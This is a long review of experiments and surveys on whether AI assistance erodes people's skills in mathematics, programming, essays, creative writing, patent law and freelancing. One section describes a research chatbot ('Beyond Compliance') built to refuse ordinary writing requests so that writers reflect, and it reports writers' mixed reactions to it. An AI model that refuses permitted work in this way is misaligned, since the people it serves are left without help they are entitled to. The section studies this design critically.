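In relative terms, ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam scores fell by 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the same as the fall in the better of the two fractions experiments. But here both practice and exam counted towards the students' grades, so they had a good reason to try.

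When the researchers sent GPT-4 the most common student message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But there was little sign that its errors in reasoning, which were much more common than its errors in arithmetic, misled students. If they had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones GPT-4 usually got wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch and so learned less from the practice.

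Students who used ordinary chat didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used the hint-giving tutor wrongly believed it had improved their exam performance.

The tutor largely removed the harm, but besides having it give hints, the researchers had supplied it with the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Even so, students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had practised with a textbook.

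Hints were harmless in mathematics but guidance was harmful in word puzzles, probably because mathematics problems share methods and word puzzles don't. A student who gets a hint about counting combinations can use the same idea on the exam, where each practice problem had a matching one. Knowing that *cabin* goes with *log* doesn't help with the next word puzzle. If this explanation is right, advice helps with later creative work only when it teaches something that applies to the next piece. A novelist might learn from an AI pointing out that every scene ends the same way, but gain little from a list of names for one character.

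### Learning less while the AI works

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026). Shen and Tamkin also report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is large by either figure, and the AI group was not significantly faster.

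The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. More than half the programmers had at least seven years' experience, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the group as mostly junior.

Quiz scores varied with how people used the AI. Four programmers who had it write the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

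Two other studies have the same weakness. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with AI help and then alone. On average, they did not reliably outperform people who had never had the AI, but those who had often reasoned aloud did better. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which people with access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

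The researchers randomised who had access to the AI, so the overall gain in that trial does not depend on how people chose to use it. The gain is good evidence that brief AI help does not always make people worse.

### Logic puzzles at a price

Chatbot help is usually optional and sometimes costs money. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) reproduced both conditions in an experiment with logic puzzles, using points instead of money. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, spent 20 minutes on puzzles during which some of them could give up points for help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, where a solved puzzle was worth one point.

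The researchers analysed 124 people, and nearly all of them seemed to improve. The measure of skill was the number of objects that people placed correctly per minute:

| Condition | Average improvement (correct objects per minute) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

People offered cheap help improved least, but the difference between them and people without AI could easily be chance (two-sided p is about 0.2). At the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI.

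Wu and colleagues also found that, at the end, people who had requested help placed fewer objects per minute (3.42) than people who had not (3.86). Although the researchers set the price of help, participants chose whether to buy it, so slower learners may have bought more because they were struggling. In that case, the help did not cause the gap.

People who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working on it before asking for help improved more. This fits the idea that people learn from their own attempts, but it is only a correlation, and more determined people may both try for longer and learn more. The number of requests did not predict improvement, after allowing for people's initial ability.

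### What a test ten minutes later can detect

When people do worse alone just after using AI, there are several possible causes. Researchers could tell them apart by testing people again later:

| Cause | What a later test should show |
|---|---|
| Lower motivation | Scores recover after a rest, or when people have a reason to try |
| Interference from advice | Scores recover once people forget the advice or learn to use it well |
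| Missed learning | Former AI users stay behind people who practised, but not below their own starting level |
| Skill decay | People fall below their own starting level, and fall further the longer they go without practice |

The logic puzzle results look most like missed learning, since almost everyone improved but people with cheap help may have improved less. The programmers' results also fit missed learning, because the programmers had no skill with Trio to lose. If AI kept doing their work for years, they would never develop that skill, which is called never-skilling.

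The effects of missed learning can last beyond the session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 people who wrote code with AI and 26 who wrote it alone. Immediately afterwards, 24% of the AI group could not remember a single line of the code they had handed in, and this rose to 41% in a later test. The figure for those who worked alone was 4% both times. However, the study tested memory of one piece of work, and someone may forget the exact words of a story while keeping everything they learned from writing it.

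None of these experiments lasted long enough to detect a decay in ability. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

Brief effects could still contribute to a long decline if they become habits. Giving up on three fraction problems doesn't mean someone has forgotten how to add, but a songwriter used to getting instant choruses from AI might start abandoning difficult verses a little sooner, and the lost practice could add up over a year. The fractions experiments make it more believable that people would start giving up sooner, though skipping a dull problem for a flat fee is very different from abandoning a song one cares about.

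## Writing with a chatbot and then writing alone

Writing is much closer to creative work than fraction problems and word puzzles are, and several teams have had people write with a chatbot and then write alone. The most famous study, from the MIT Media Lab, mostly measured people's brain activity while they were using ChatGPT, and only a handful of them later wrote without it, though the study is widely taken to show that ChatGPT dulls the mind. Larger randomised experiments that tested unaided writing have mostly found small gains.

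The argument for creative decline assumes that nothing makes up for the practice people miss when AI does the work. In writing, a chatbot might make up for some of it, because its drafts are also examples to learn from.

### Essays written under an electrode cap

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the third with no tools. Everyone wrote three essays in separate sessions, using the same method each time. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students from universities around Boston who had 20 minutes to answer questions such as whether people should always think before they speak.

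The participants wore caps fitted with electrodes while they wrote. The electrodes recorded the tiny voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). For each pair of electrodes, the researchers estimated how strongly the two signals were statistically linked. They call this connectivity, and they calculated it separately for slower and faster brain rhythms, such as theta, alpha and beta waves.

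Brain connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and many struggled to quote from them minutes after handing them in.

None of these results measures lost ability, because the ChatGPT users had ChatGPT in all three sessions. People may do less mental work while using ChatGPT and still be able to write without it. Someone who cannot quote a sentence that ChatGPT wrote may still remember sentences they wrote themselves. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the users' weaker sense of ownership may be accurate, since they had written less of their essays.

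Connectivity is also hard to interpret as a sign of how well someone is thinking. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It might mean that a person is deeply engaged, or that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that people's connectivity may differ because of how they shift their attention, which strategy they use or how motivated they are.

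### Eighteen people swap conditions

The fourth session comes closest to a test of ability. Eighteen people returned, and each wrote again on a topic from an earlier session. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and those who had written alone now used ChatGPT.

When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as "under-engagement". Adam Green, a neuroscientist who studies creativity, told Scientific American that the finding fits creativity researchers' worry that overusing AI leaves people less practised at producing ideas.

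One simpler explanation is that the former ChatGPT users had less practice. They were writing without tools for the first time in the study, whereas the people who had worked without tools had already written three essays that way. The former ChatGPT users may have been less used to the task but no worse at it than before. They wrote no unaided essay at the start, so the study cannot show whether their ability declined.

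Rewriting an old essay also differs from writing a new one, as Green noted. A former ChatGPT user might have been trying to remember ChatGPT's arguments instead of thinking of new ones. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups who return to a familiar question with the same tool as before, which would separate the effect of switching tools from that of repetition.

Connectivity rose in the people who switched the other way, from writing alone to using ChatGPT, although the earlier sessions had linked ChatGPT with low connectivity. Perhaps it takes more thought to compare a chatbot's text with one's own earlier essay than to accept the text without having written one. Kosmyna suggested that students might do better if they tried a task alone before getting AI help. The idea is reasonable, but this session was far too small to establish it. If the 18 people were split evenly, the two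 groups would have had to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What the critics found, and what the researchers reply

Even the first three sessions had few participants. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study like this would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80% chance would require about 100 people, nearly twice as many as took part. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

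The statistics are also hard to check. The researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes, and about 50 of those could come out significant by chance. The preprint mentions a correction for multiple comparisons but does not make clear how consistently the researchers applied it.

A subtler problem is that they compared groups by counting "significant connections", meaning pairs of electrodes whose link was significantly stronger in one group than in another. If people writing alone had slightly stronger links on ten pairs and ChatGPT users had much stronger links on two, the count would be ten to two in favour of writing alone, even if the ChatGPT users had more connectivity in total. In the beta band, the count favoured ChatGPT users over people writing alone.

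The commentary also points out contradictions. The preprint reports in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essays more accurately than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but its discussion reports the opposite. The quoting results from the earlier sessions also don't fit very well with the researchers' idea of "cognitive debt", which is that the effort people save by using a tool causes them problems later. This should apply to some degree to anyone who hands over part of the work, but people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who had no tools.

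Kosmyna and Hauptmann had already conceded some of the limitations on their project page, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They call the findings preliminary and warn that the results may not apply to tasks other than educational essays. They also note that they did not separate coming up with ideas from writing them down, and they leave long-term effects on creativity to future studies. Kosmyna told *Scientific American* that the study cannot show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think.

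In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) reject the claim that chatbots make people "dumber" and ask reporters to avoid words such as "harm", "damage" and "brain rot". That is fair, but their paper's abstract invites such reports by stating that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. For the first three sessions, this compares people who were using ChatGPT with people who weren't, rather than the two groups' ability to write.

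### Learning about carbon capture

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes two sessions with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Students who had been allowed to use AI later scored higher without it. Contractor and Reyes also collected essays that students wrote without AI.

In the first session, the students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of roughly 500 words on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, and proctors watched both groups. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without AI. They had not expected another test, and hardly any had looked up the topic in the meantime.

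These are the estimated effects of being allowed to use AI:

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day, no AI | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Essay in the first session, AI allowed | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Test a week later, no AI | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay a week later, no AI | 0.24 | 0.083 |

Riva and colleagues report the first figure as 0.27, a trivial difference. On that test, students without AI answered 56% of the questions correctly, and AI access added about 7 percentage points. A week later, it added about 4 points.

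The first day's gain may be slightly overestimated. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the effect. Leaving out everyone who admitted breaking the rules nearly halves the gain, to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating didn't inflate those results, but neither is quite significant at the usual level. They only suggest a lasting gain, though they are fairly good evidence against a large loss.

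However, the trial mainly measured knowledge of a topic. The tests covered facts and concepts, and graders scored the essays on accuracy, use of evidence, relevance, organisation and style, but not on originality. The later essays improved most in their use of evidence, as one would expect from students who knew more about carbon capture. Their style and clarity also improved, by 0.27 standard deviations. The students may have learned something about writing, but people also tend to write more clearly about things they understand.

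The students allowed to use AI missed little writing practice. They spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing and note-taking, which is under two minutes of a session lasting about half an hour. They spent most of that time on reading and searching instead. So neither this trial nor the week-long ChatGPT experiment can show what happens to people who stop writing for months.

It does give some evidence on homogenisation. Essays by students with AI access were no more alike than other students' essays, either while those students had access or a week later. But the researchers compared each essay only with essays on the same question by students given the same introductory reading. Those essays were already very similar, which may have left little room for AI to make them more so.

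### Practising cover letters

Cover letters are a better test of writing itself. Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to practise writing them either with an AI tool or alone, then had everyone write without AI. Before the experiment, they asked other people to predict the result, and these forecasters expected practice with AI to hinder learning.

People who had practised with AI improved more than those who had practised alone, by 0.40 standard deviations, contrary to what the forecasters had predicted. With a difference of that size, about 66% of them would improve more than the average person who practised alone. They had also made less effort, as measured by time, keystrokes and their own ratings.

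Lira and colleagues think the AI helped by supplying good examples suited to the task. To test this, they ran another experiment with an extra group, who saw a cover letter written by AI but could not edit it. These people later wrote about as well as those who had used the tool. As before, people who had used the tool wrote better than those who had practised alone, this time by 0.31 standard deviations. In both experiments, this advantage remained in a writing test the next day.

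These results seriously challenge the assumption that nothing replaces missed practice. People did less of the work and still learned more, apparently because reading one good letter taught them more than struggling with a bad one. Art students copy paintings and young poets imitate older ones for much the same reason.

But the gains may not continue with years of AI use, because examples probably have diminishing returns. Someone who has never seen a good cover letter can learn a lot from the first one but very little from the hundredth, and they miss more practice with each letter the AI writes for them. The comparison group also had neither examples nor a teacher, so a letter by a skilled human writer might have helped just as much.

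Cover letters are also among the most conventional things people write. Employers expect a certain structure and tone, so someone who learns to imitate a good example will usually do better. A short story that closely follows a good example may be well written but unoriginal. Researchers could test whether the result applies to creative writing by repeating the experiment with stories. Judges could rate the stories written without AI for originality as well as quality, and the researchers could check whether people who had seen AI's stories went on to write more similar ones.

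### Beginners and experts

Some studies have found that AI improves people's writing while they have it without teaching them much. Riva and colleagues describe a randomised study of 117 university students that showed neither harm nor a lasting benefit. ChatGPT raised essay scores, but those who used it did not gain significantly more knowledge than students in other conditions or become better at applying it elsewhere.

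A longer experiment followed 133 patent lawyers for three months. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. But when they all later did a task without AI, the gains were concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the junior lawyers showed no gain on average.

Perhaps senior lawyers know enough to recognise what is good about an AI's draft, while juniors can use the draft without understanding why it works. If so, the people whose work improves most with AI may learn the least from it. The cover letters suggest another possibility, that beginners learn easily from examples when the form is simple. A patent application is much harder to imitate than a one-page letter because its wording determines what the patent protects.

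### Asking for explanations or asking for an essay

Contractor and Reyes also looked at how students had used AI. A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted the users by whether ChatGPT had worked with them, for instance by explaining concepts, or had done the work for them. The table compares each kind of user with students who were not allowed AI, in standard deviations:

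| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay with AI allowed | Essay a week later, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with it | 61% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Some of each | 27% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Having it do the work | 9% | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays in the first session. A week later, they were slightly behind students who had never had AI.

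The students in the last row did not later score significantly below students without AI, but there were only about six or seven of them, so this is weak evidence for asking for explanations. They had also chosen to use ChatGPT this way, so they may have cared less about the topic.

A detector classified 57% of the first essays by students in the middle row as AI-generated text, so these students had handed over a lot of the writing. A week later, they still did about as well as the students who had mainly asked for explanations. Letting AI write part of an essay may do little harm to learning if people also use it to understand the subject.

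Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose how people would use the AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments that steered learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves, for instance by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. In four of these, including Bastani and colleagues' experiment with an AI mathematics tutor that gave hints, the learners later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher than those who had used the same AI more freely. The other two showed no such benefit. In one of them, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam results were no better.

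So the way people use AI probably affects what they learn, although telling them to use it well may not be enough. All six experiments measured knowledge or exam performance. But in the best direct evidence on creative tasks, the people in Toronto who got guidance on word puzzles later did worse than those who had never had help.

### Questions for actors

Some designers have built this idea into tools for creative work. *Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) describes Actor's Note, a journal for actors. Many actors prepare for a role by writing diary entries in the character's voice, but after a long rehearsal they often can't bring themselves to start one. Actor's Note uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate three questions a day, based on the script, the role and the stage of rehearsals, but it doesn't write any of the diary. An actor playing Hamlet might have to write what Hamlet remembers about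 his father's voice.

Kang tested a question-based journaling tool for 14 days with 29 professional and student actors. Each actor used the tool for part of the time and wrote freely for the rest, in random order. With the questions, they found journaling less of a burden and felt more motivated and more confident about their acting. They also used a wider range of words, including more words for emotions. The first three results are self-reported, and the analysis of word use covers what the actors wrote while they could see the questions.

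After the tool was gone, the actors rated how much they still remembered its style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions, averaging 4.87 on a seven-point scale. Kang calls this "high" and concludes that they had formed a lasting habit, but the average is less than one point above the midpoint of 4. The ratings are also self-reports, which don't show whether the actors' unaided diaries or performances had improved.

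The experiment also had no condition in which AI wrote the diary, so it can't show that the AI's refusal to write made the difference. A printed list of questions from a director might have worked as well, though actors said they told the AI things they would have hidden from a director.

Kang rightly argues that designers should judge such tools mainly by how well people perform once the tool is gone. Researchers could test Actor's Note this way by having actors prepare a new role alone after using it for a few months, and having directors judge the results without knowing who had used it.

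### Chatbots that refuse to help

A writer who wants a finished paragraph can open an ordinary chatbot instead of one that asks questions. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026) explores a stronger measure, a chatbot that refuses ordinary requests such as "write the start of a story". The refusal is meant to make writers stop and consider whether AI is the best help for their task.

The researchers designed several ways for the chatbot to refuse. It could explain that it lacked the human experience to do the job, tell the writer what they would miss by asking AI, or suggest other things to do, such as visiting a café to collect details for a setting. It could refuse at once or first ask why the writer wanted help. Its tone could be humorous, romantic or critical.

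They then interviewed 22 creative writers about their reactions. Whether a refusal encouraged reflection depended on the writer's beliefs about writing, the stage of the work and the role the writer wanted AI to play. One writer in an earlier round of interviews wanted a good reason for being refused. Qin and colleagues also note that people may react against a tool that seems to take away their control.

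These are opinions about refusals, and nobody measured whether the writers wrote more or better afterwards. A refusal could preserve a skill only if writers responded by doing the writing themselves. Some presumably would, but others would go to a different chatbot, and a few might give up on the story.

### Paying for originality

Changing the reward is another way to change how people use AI, and people can still use an ordinary chatbot. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and another 400 write product pitches for a digital camera. The researchers randomly decided who could use an AI assistant and whether the bonus depended on originality or technical quality.

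Most of the people who had AI asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with someone waking up. But people almost always revised the drafts or gave the AI more specific instructions, which made their final versions much more varied.

AI users whose bonus depended on originality copied less of the AI's text word for word. Their writing was also more varied than that of AI users paid for technical quality, although the difference was statistically significant only for the product pitches. It was slightly weaker technically and still less varied than the writing of people without AI.

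Much of the extra variety seems to have come from people's own editing. Story writers paid for originality spent up to 50% more time on their instructions to the AI than those paid for quality, but the extra time did not make their stories correspondingly more varied.

The promise of money for originality may not have caused the difference. The originality bonus went only to the top entries in an imaginary competition, while anyone whose work was good enough could earn the quality bonus. Competition alone might have made people work harder. Researchers could test this by also running a competition for technical quality.

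The experiment tested people only while they had AI, so it can't show whether the reward protected their ability to write alone, but it does give some evidence of how much practice they missed. Story writers with AI spent 18.6 minutes writing, only two minutes less than those without it. But they spent some of that time reading and correcting the AI's drafts, which is practice in editing more than in inventing a story. If people learn mainly by producing their own text, a reward for originality should preserve more of that practice than a reward for competent work.

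Participants with more experience of AI relied more heavily on its suggestions, and their writing was more alike. Jo and Raghavan found no sign that they had learned to be more original with it. Regular use may have made them more willing to accept the AI's suggestions, but people who readily accept such suggestions are also more likely to become regular users.

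## What professional writers and freelancers still practise

The argument that AI will erode creative ability depends on people practising less when AI does the work. In the experiments on essays and cover letters, researchers controlled who could use AI and when. At work, people or their clients decide which tasks to hand over. A copywriter loses little creative practice by handing over the proofreading but may lose most of it by handing over the ideas.

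Few studies have tested how well professionals work without AI after months of using it. The main one is the three-month experiment with patent lawyers. Most of the other evidence is self-reported by professionals, and some of the best-known claims are arguments made without measuring skill.

### What 403 writers reported

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 people who write for a living. Marketing was the most common industry, and only 33 respondents worked in the arts.

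The survey measured "skill maintenance" by asking people how much effort they put into developing 21 skills, compared with before they used generative AI. Six were writing skills, such as developing a character's voice. The others were cognitive skills, social skills such as persuading clients, and tacit skills, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words.

The average answer was 4.59 on a seven-point scale, and 4.65 for writing skills. If 4 meant no change, which seems likely, the writers felt they were putting in slightly more effort on average than before. If we can trust their answers, this counts against the idea that professionals who use AI generally stop working on their skills.

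Varanasi and colleagues also asked how far the writers saw AI as a rival and how far as a collaborator. The table shows how much more effort writers reported for each one-standard-deviation increase in either attitude. The effort is also in standard deviations:

| Type of skill | Seeing AI as a rival | Seeing AI as a collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Cognitive | 0.14 | 0.13 |
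| Social | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Tacit | 0.23 | 0.08 |

All four links with rivalry were statistically significant, but for collaboration only the link with cognitive skills was. Varanasi and colleagues write in their abstract that collaboration comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration". Their survey did not measure deterioration, and writers who saw AI as a collaborator did not report less effort on any type of skill.

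The researchers sorted the writers into four profiles. The 146 who strongly saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator reported the most effort overall, about half a point more than the 65 who saw it as neither. But effort on writing skills did not differ significantly between the profiles.

Part of that half-point may come from people who tend to agree with survey statements, since they would call AI both a rival and a collaborator and also report more effort. That tendency probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same group rated their own productivity lower than writers who saw AI only as a collaborator did. The survey also can't show that rivalry makes people practise, because writers who already care a great deal about their craft may be quicker to see AI as a rival.

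### Which skills writers let go

The writers' comments explain some of these choices. One copywriter did contract work for an agency that required AI. There was less room for creative input than five years earlier, so the copywriter put less energy into it. A business writer had spent less time learning new skills because AI could do the work.

Other writers left proofreading and summarising to AI and worked harder on storytelling, content strategy and brand voice, the recognisable way a company sounds in print. Writers who saw AI as a rival often concentrated on the same skills, hoping to offer clients something AI couldn't. An advertising editor reported putting in almost more effort than before because AI-assisted copy needed a human touch.

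Giving up proofreading to spend more time on storytelling is hardly a creative decline. A more worrying group stopped working on skills they had only partly learned, because AI could fill the gaps. Writers in the survey used AI most for tasks such as those outside their expertise, and least for tasks they were expert in. Even a writer with twenty years' experience who is good at dialogue but bad at plotting might therefore keep practising dialogue and never learn to plot, which would be never-skilling in one part of the craft.

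### Why people misjudge their own skills

All of this evidence comes from writers' accounts of themselves. Varanasi and colleagues asked about effort because they thought writers would give unreliable answers about skill loss. Writers may not notice that they have got worse, and working with AI can feel like practice even if they could no longer do the task alone. Some may notice but not want to admit it. Asking about effort only partly avoids this problem, since writers competing with AI for work have good reason to say they are investing in storytelling.

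People can also report a loss that hasn't happened. *When AI Sparks Less* (Endres, Schöttl and Baisch, 2026), an experiment with 82 people, found that using generative AI lowered people's motivation to do the task for its own sake, their "domain-relevant" skills (knowledge and technique in the field) and their "creativity-relevant" skills. The skills were almost certainly self-rated, so this is probably not direct evidence for the erosion argument. The paper's subtitle refers to "self-perceived creativity", and the paper concludes that AI may undermine people's perceptions of their own competence.

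AI can easily make people feel less knowledgeable without removing their knowledge. Participants rated their creative performance about the same whether or not they had used AI, so they seem to have felt less able without thinking they had done worse. That fits Gupta and Shabista's suggestion that people credit the AI and lose confidence in themselves. Lower confidence or motivation is not a loss of skill, though either could eventually lead people to practise less.

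Surveys that ask writers about their own ability are weak evidence of whether it has declined. The high-school students who practised mathematics with a chatbot, for example, did not realise they had learned less.

### Illustrators who stop sooner

Observed behaviour is better evidence of practice than self-reports. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with professional illustrators that AI quickly improved their pictures but made further work improve them much less. Many illustrators accepted lower final quality to save time.

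A hypothetical example shows why stopping early could be a reasonable choice with AI. Suppose an illustrator working alone reaches a quality of 5 out of 10 after two hours and 9 after six. With AI, the same illustrator reaches 7 after two hours but only 8 after six. The last four hours add 4 points without AI, so they are probably worth it. They add only 1 point with AI, so the illustrator may well stop after two hours and take another job.

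This supports the premise that AI reduces practice in at least some creative work. If illustrators regularly stop early, they miss the hours they would have spent solving the hardest problems in a picture. But Chen and colleagues measured how illustrators worked with AI, not whether they later drew worse without it.

### Patent lawyers after three months

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested 133 patent lawyers, from 11 US law firms, without AI. Drafting a patent takes careful writing but less invention than writing a story.

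*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) is the plan for the experiment, publicly registered in advance. The researchers would randomly give some lawyers a specialised AI tool, train them to use it, and let them use it in their daily work. About half as many lawyers would work without it. Everyone would draft part of a patent and then critique and correct two existing drafts, a task called redlining. Experts who did not know who had used AI would score the results for qualities such as technical accuracy, clarity and legal strength.

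Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Junior lawyers' drafts improved more than senior lawyers' did. At 90 days, everyone did the redlining without AI. A Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives these results:

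| Experience | Effect of three months with AI on unaided redlining |
|---|---|
| Seven years or more | 0.45 standard deviations better |
| Less than seven years | No average gain, but scores more spread out |

A gain of 0.45 means that about 67% of the senior lawyers who had used AI would outscore the average senior lawyer who hadn't. The senior lawyers apparently became better judges of patents while AI helped them write. This counts against Gupta and Shabista's view that people's judgement weakens when AI produces the work, at least over three months and for people who have already drafted many patents themselves.

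However, the unaided test covered reviewing patents, while the AI mainly helped with writing them. If the erosion argument is right, drafting is the skill most likely to decline. A lawyer could get better at spotting weak claims but slower at drafting good ones, and this test would show only the improvement.

The result for junior lawyers is much less certain than headlines suggest. Only 24 juniors did the unaided redlining, 17 who had previously worked with AI and seven who had not. In a simple comparison of groups this small, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so juniors may have gained as much as seniors did, or lost as much. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the experiment, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Google paid for the study and supplied the tool, and six of the seven researchers work there.

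### What this means for people learning a craft

Experts may still learn more than novices from working with AI. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, so they were still practising their judgement. Novices more often delegated the task, pasted in the result and checked it only superficially. But participants who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to complete less of the task, which gives a junior with a deadline a reason to delegate.

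A junior whose drafts have improved may also overestimate how much they have learned. Autor warned in Fortune that "young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). Employers who see only the finished drafts could make the same mistake.

Some people do learn from AI at work. Riva and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant trained on text from the company's top performers. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved 30% more. When the assistant stopped working, agents kept part of the improvement.

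The difference may be how soon people get feedback. A support agent handles many short conversations and soon sees whether a reply has solved the problem, while a patent lawyer may not learn of a weakness in a patent until someone challenges it years later. A young novelist's situation is more like the lawyer's.

Cline (2026) argues that AI disrupts the apprenticeship through which lawyers become experts. Young lawyers have traditionally learned by drafting and researching under supervision, and by finding out how confident to be when the answer is unclear. The patent experiment included too few juniors to test this argument.

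### From writing to correcting

Freelancers have even less protection than junior lawyers, because they often have no employer to train them. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers are losing the paid jobs they used to learn from.

Rajpal cites research showing that demand for freelancers fell after tools such as ChatGPT became widely available, most sharply in coding, content writing and image generation. In another study, freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings, and top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest.

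In interviews that Rajpal and others are still conducting, freelancers report that clients now generate routine work themselves, find it unsatisfactory, and hire someone to correct it for less than they once paid for original writing. A content writer who used to spend the day writing articles now spends it removing errors from an AI's articles. Rajpal predicts that writing skill will fade from disuse and that better AI will then take over the correcting too, which would leave freelancers without their old skill or a new one that clients will pay for.

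Translators have already gone through the first part of this change, as better machine translation turned much of their work into post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft. Clients pay less for post-editing than for translating from scratch, even though fixing a fluent but inaccurate sentence can take more care than writing a new one.

This precedent shows that a machine can turn a writing job into a correcting job. Rajpal gives no evidence that post-editors became worse at translating unaided, and the argument about skill depends on such evidence. Correcting is also a kind of practice, and a translator who fixes subtle errors all day may become very good at noticing them. But it is poor practice at coming up with a first version, which matters more to a novelist or songwriter than to someone translating an instruction manual.

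If Rajpal is right, a freelancer could lose practice without choosing to use AI, because clients have changed the jobs on offer. Ferdman had this kind of pressure in mind when arguing that individual willpower is not enough. Rajpal proposes that freelance platforms provide training and that correction work be paid fairly, and asks whether correction jobs could also be designed to teach people something.

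### Screenwriters and playwrights try Fabula

Fabula is an experimental app from Google DeepMind that plans a story scene by scene and can write the script. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) discussed the app with 42 writing experts, including screenwriters, playwrights and academics. Twenty-five of them used the app in writing sessions.

Many of the experts worried about losing skills. One television producer and screenwriter warned that "skills get lost" and disliked the idea of becoming just an "arbiter of what is good or bad". A theatre producer wondered whether AI tools teach people to become "prompt writers" instead of writers. Several were thinking more of learners than of themselves. A comedian and playwright was glad not to have had Fabula as a child, because relying on it would have been too tempting.

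These are informed opinions, but nobody tested the writers' skills before or after they used Fabula. Mirowski and colleagues note that people outside universities were already discussing AI and deskilling, so some writers may have been repeating what they had heard about the MIT essay study.

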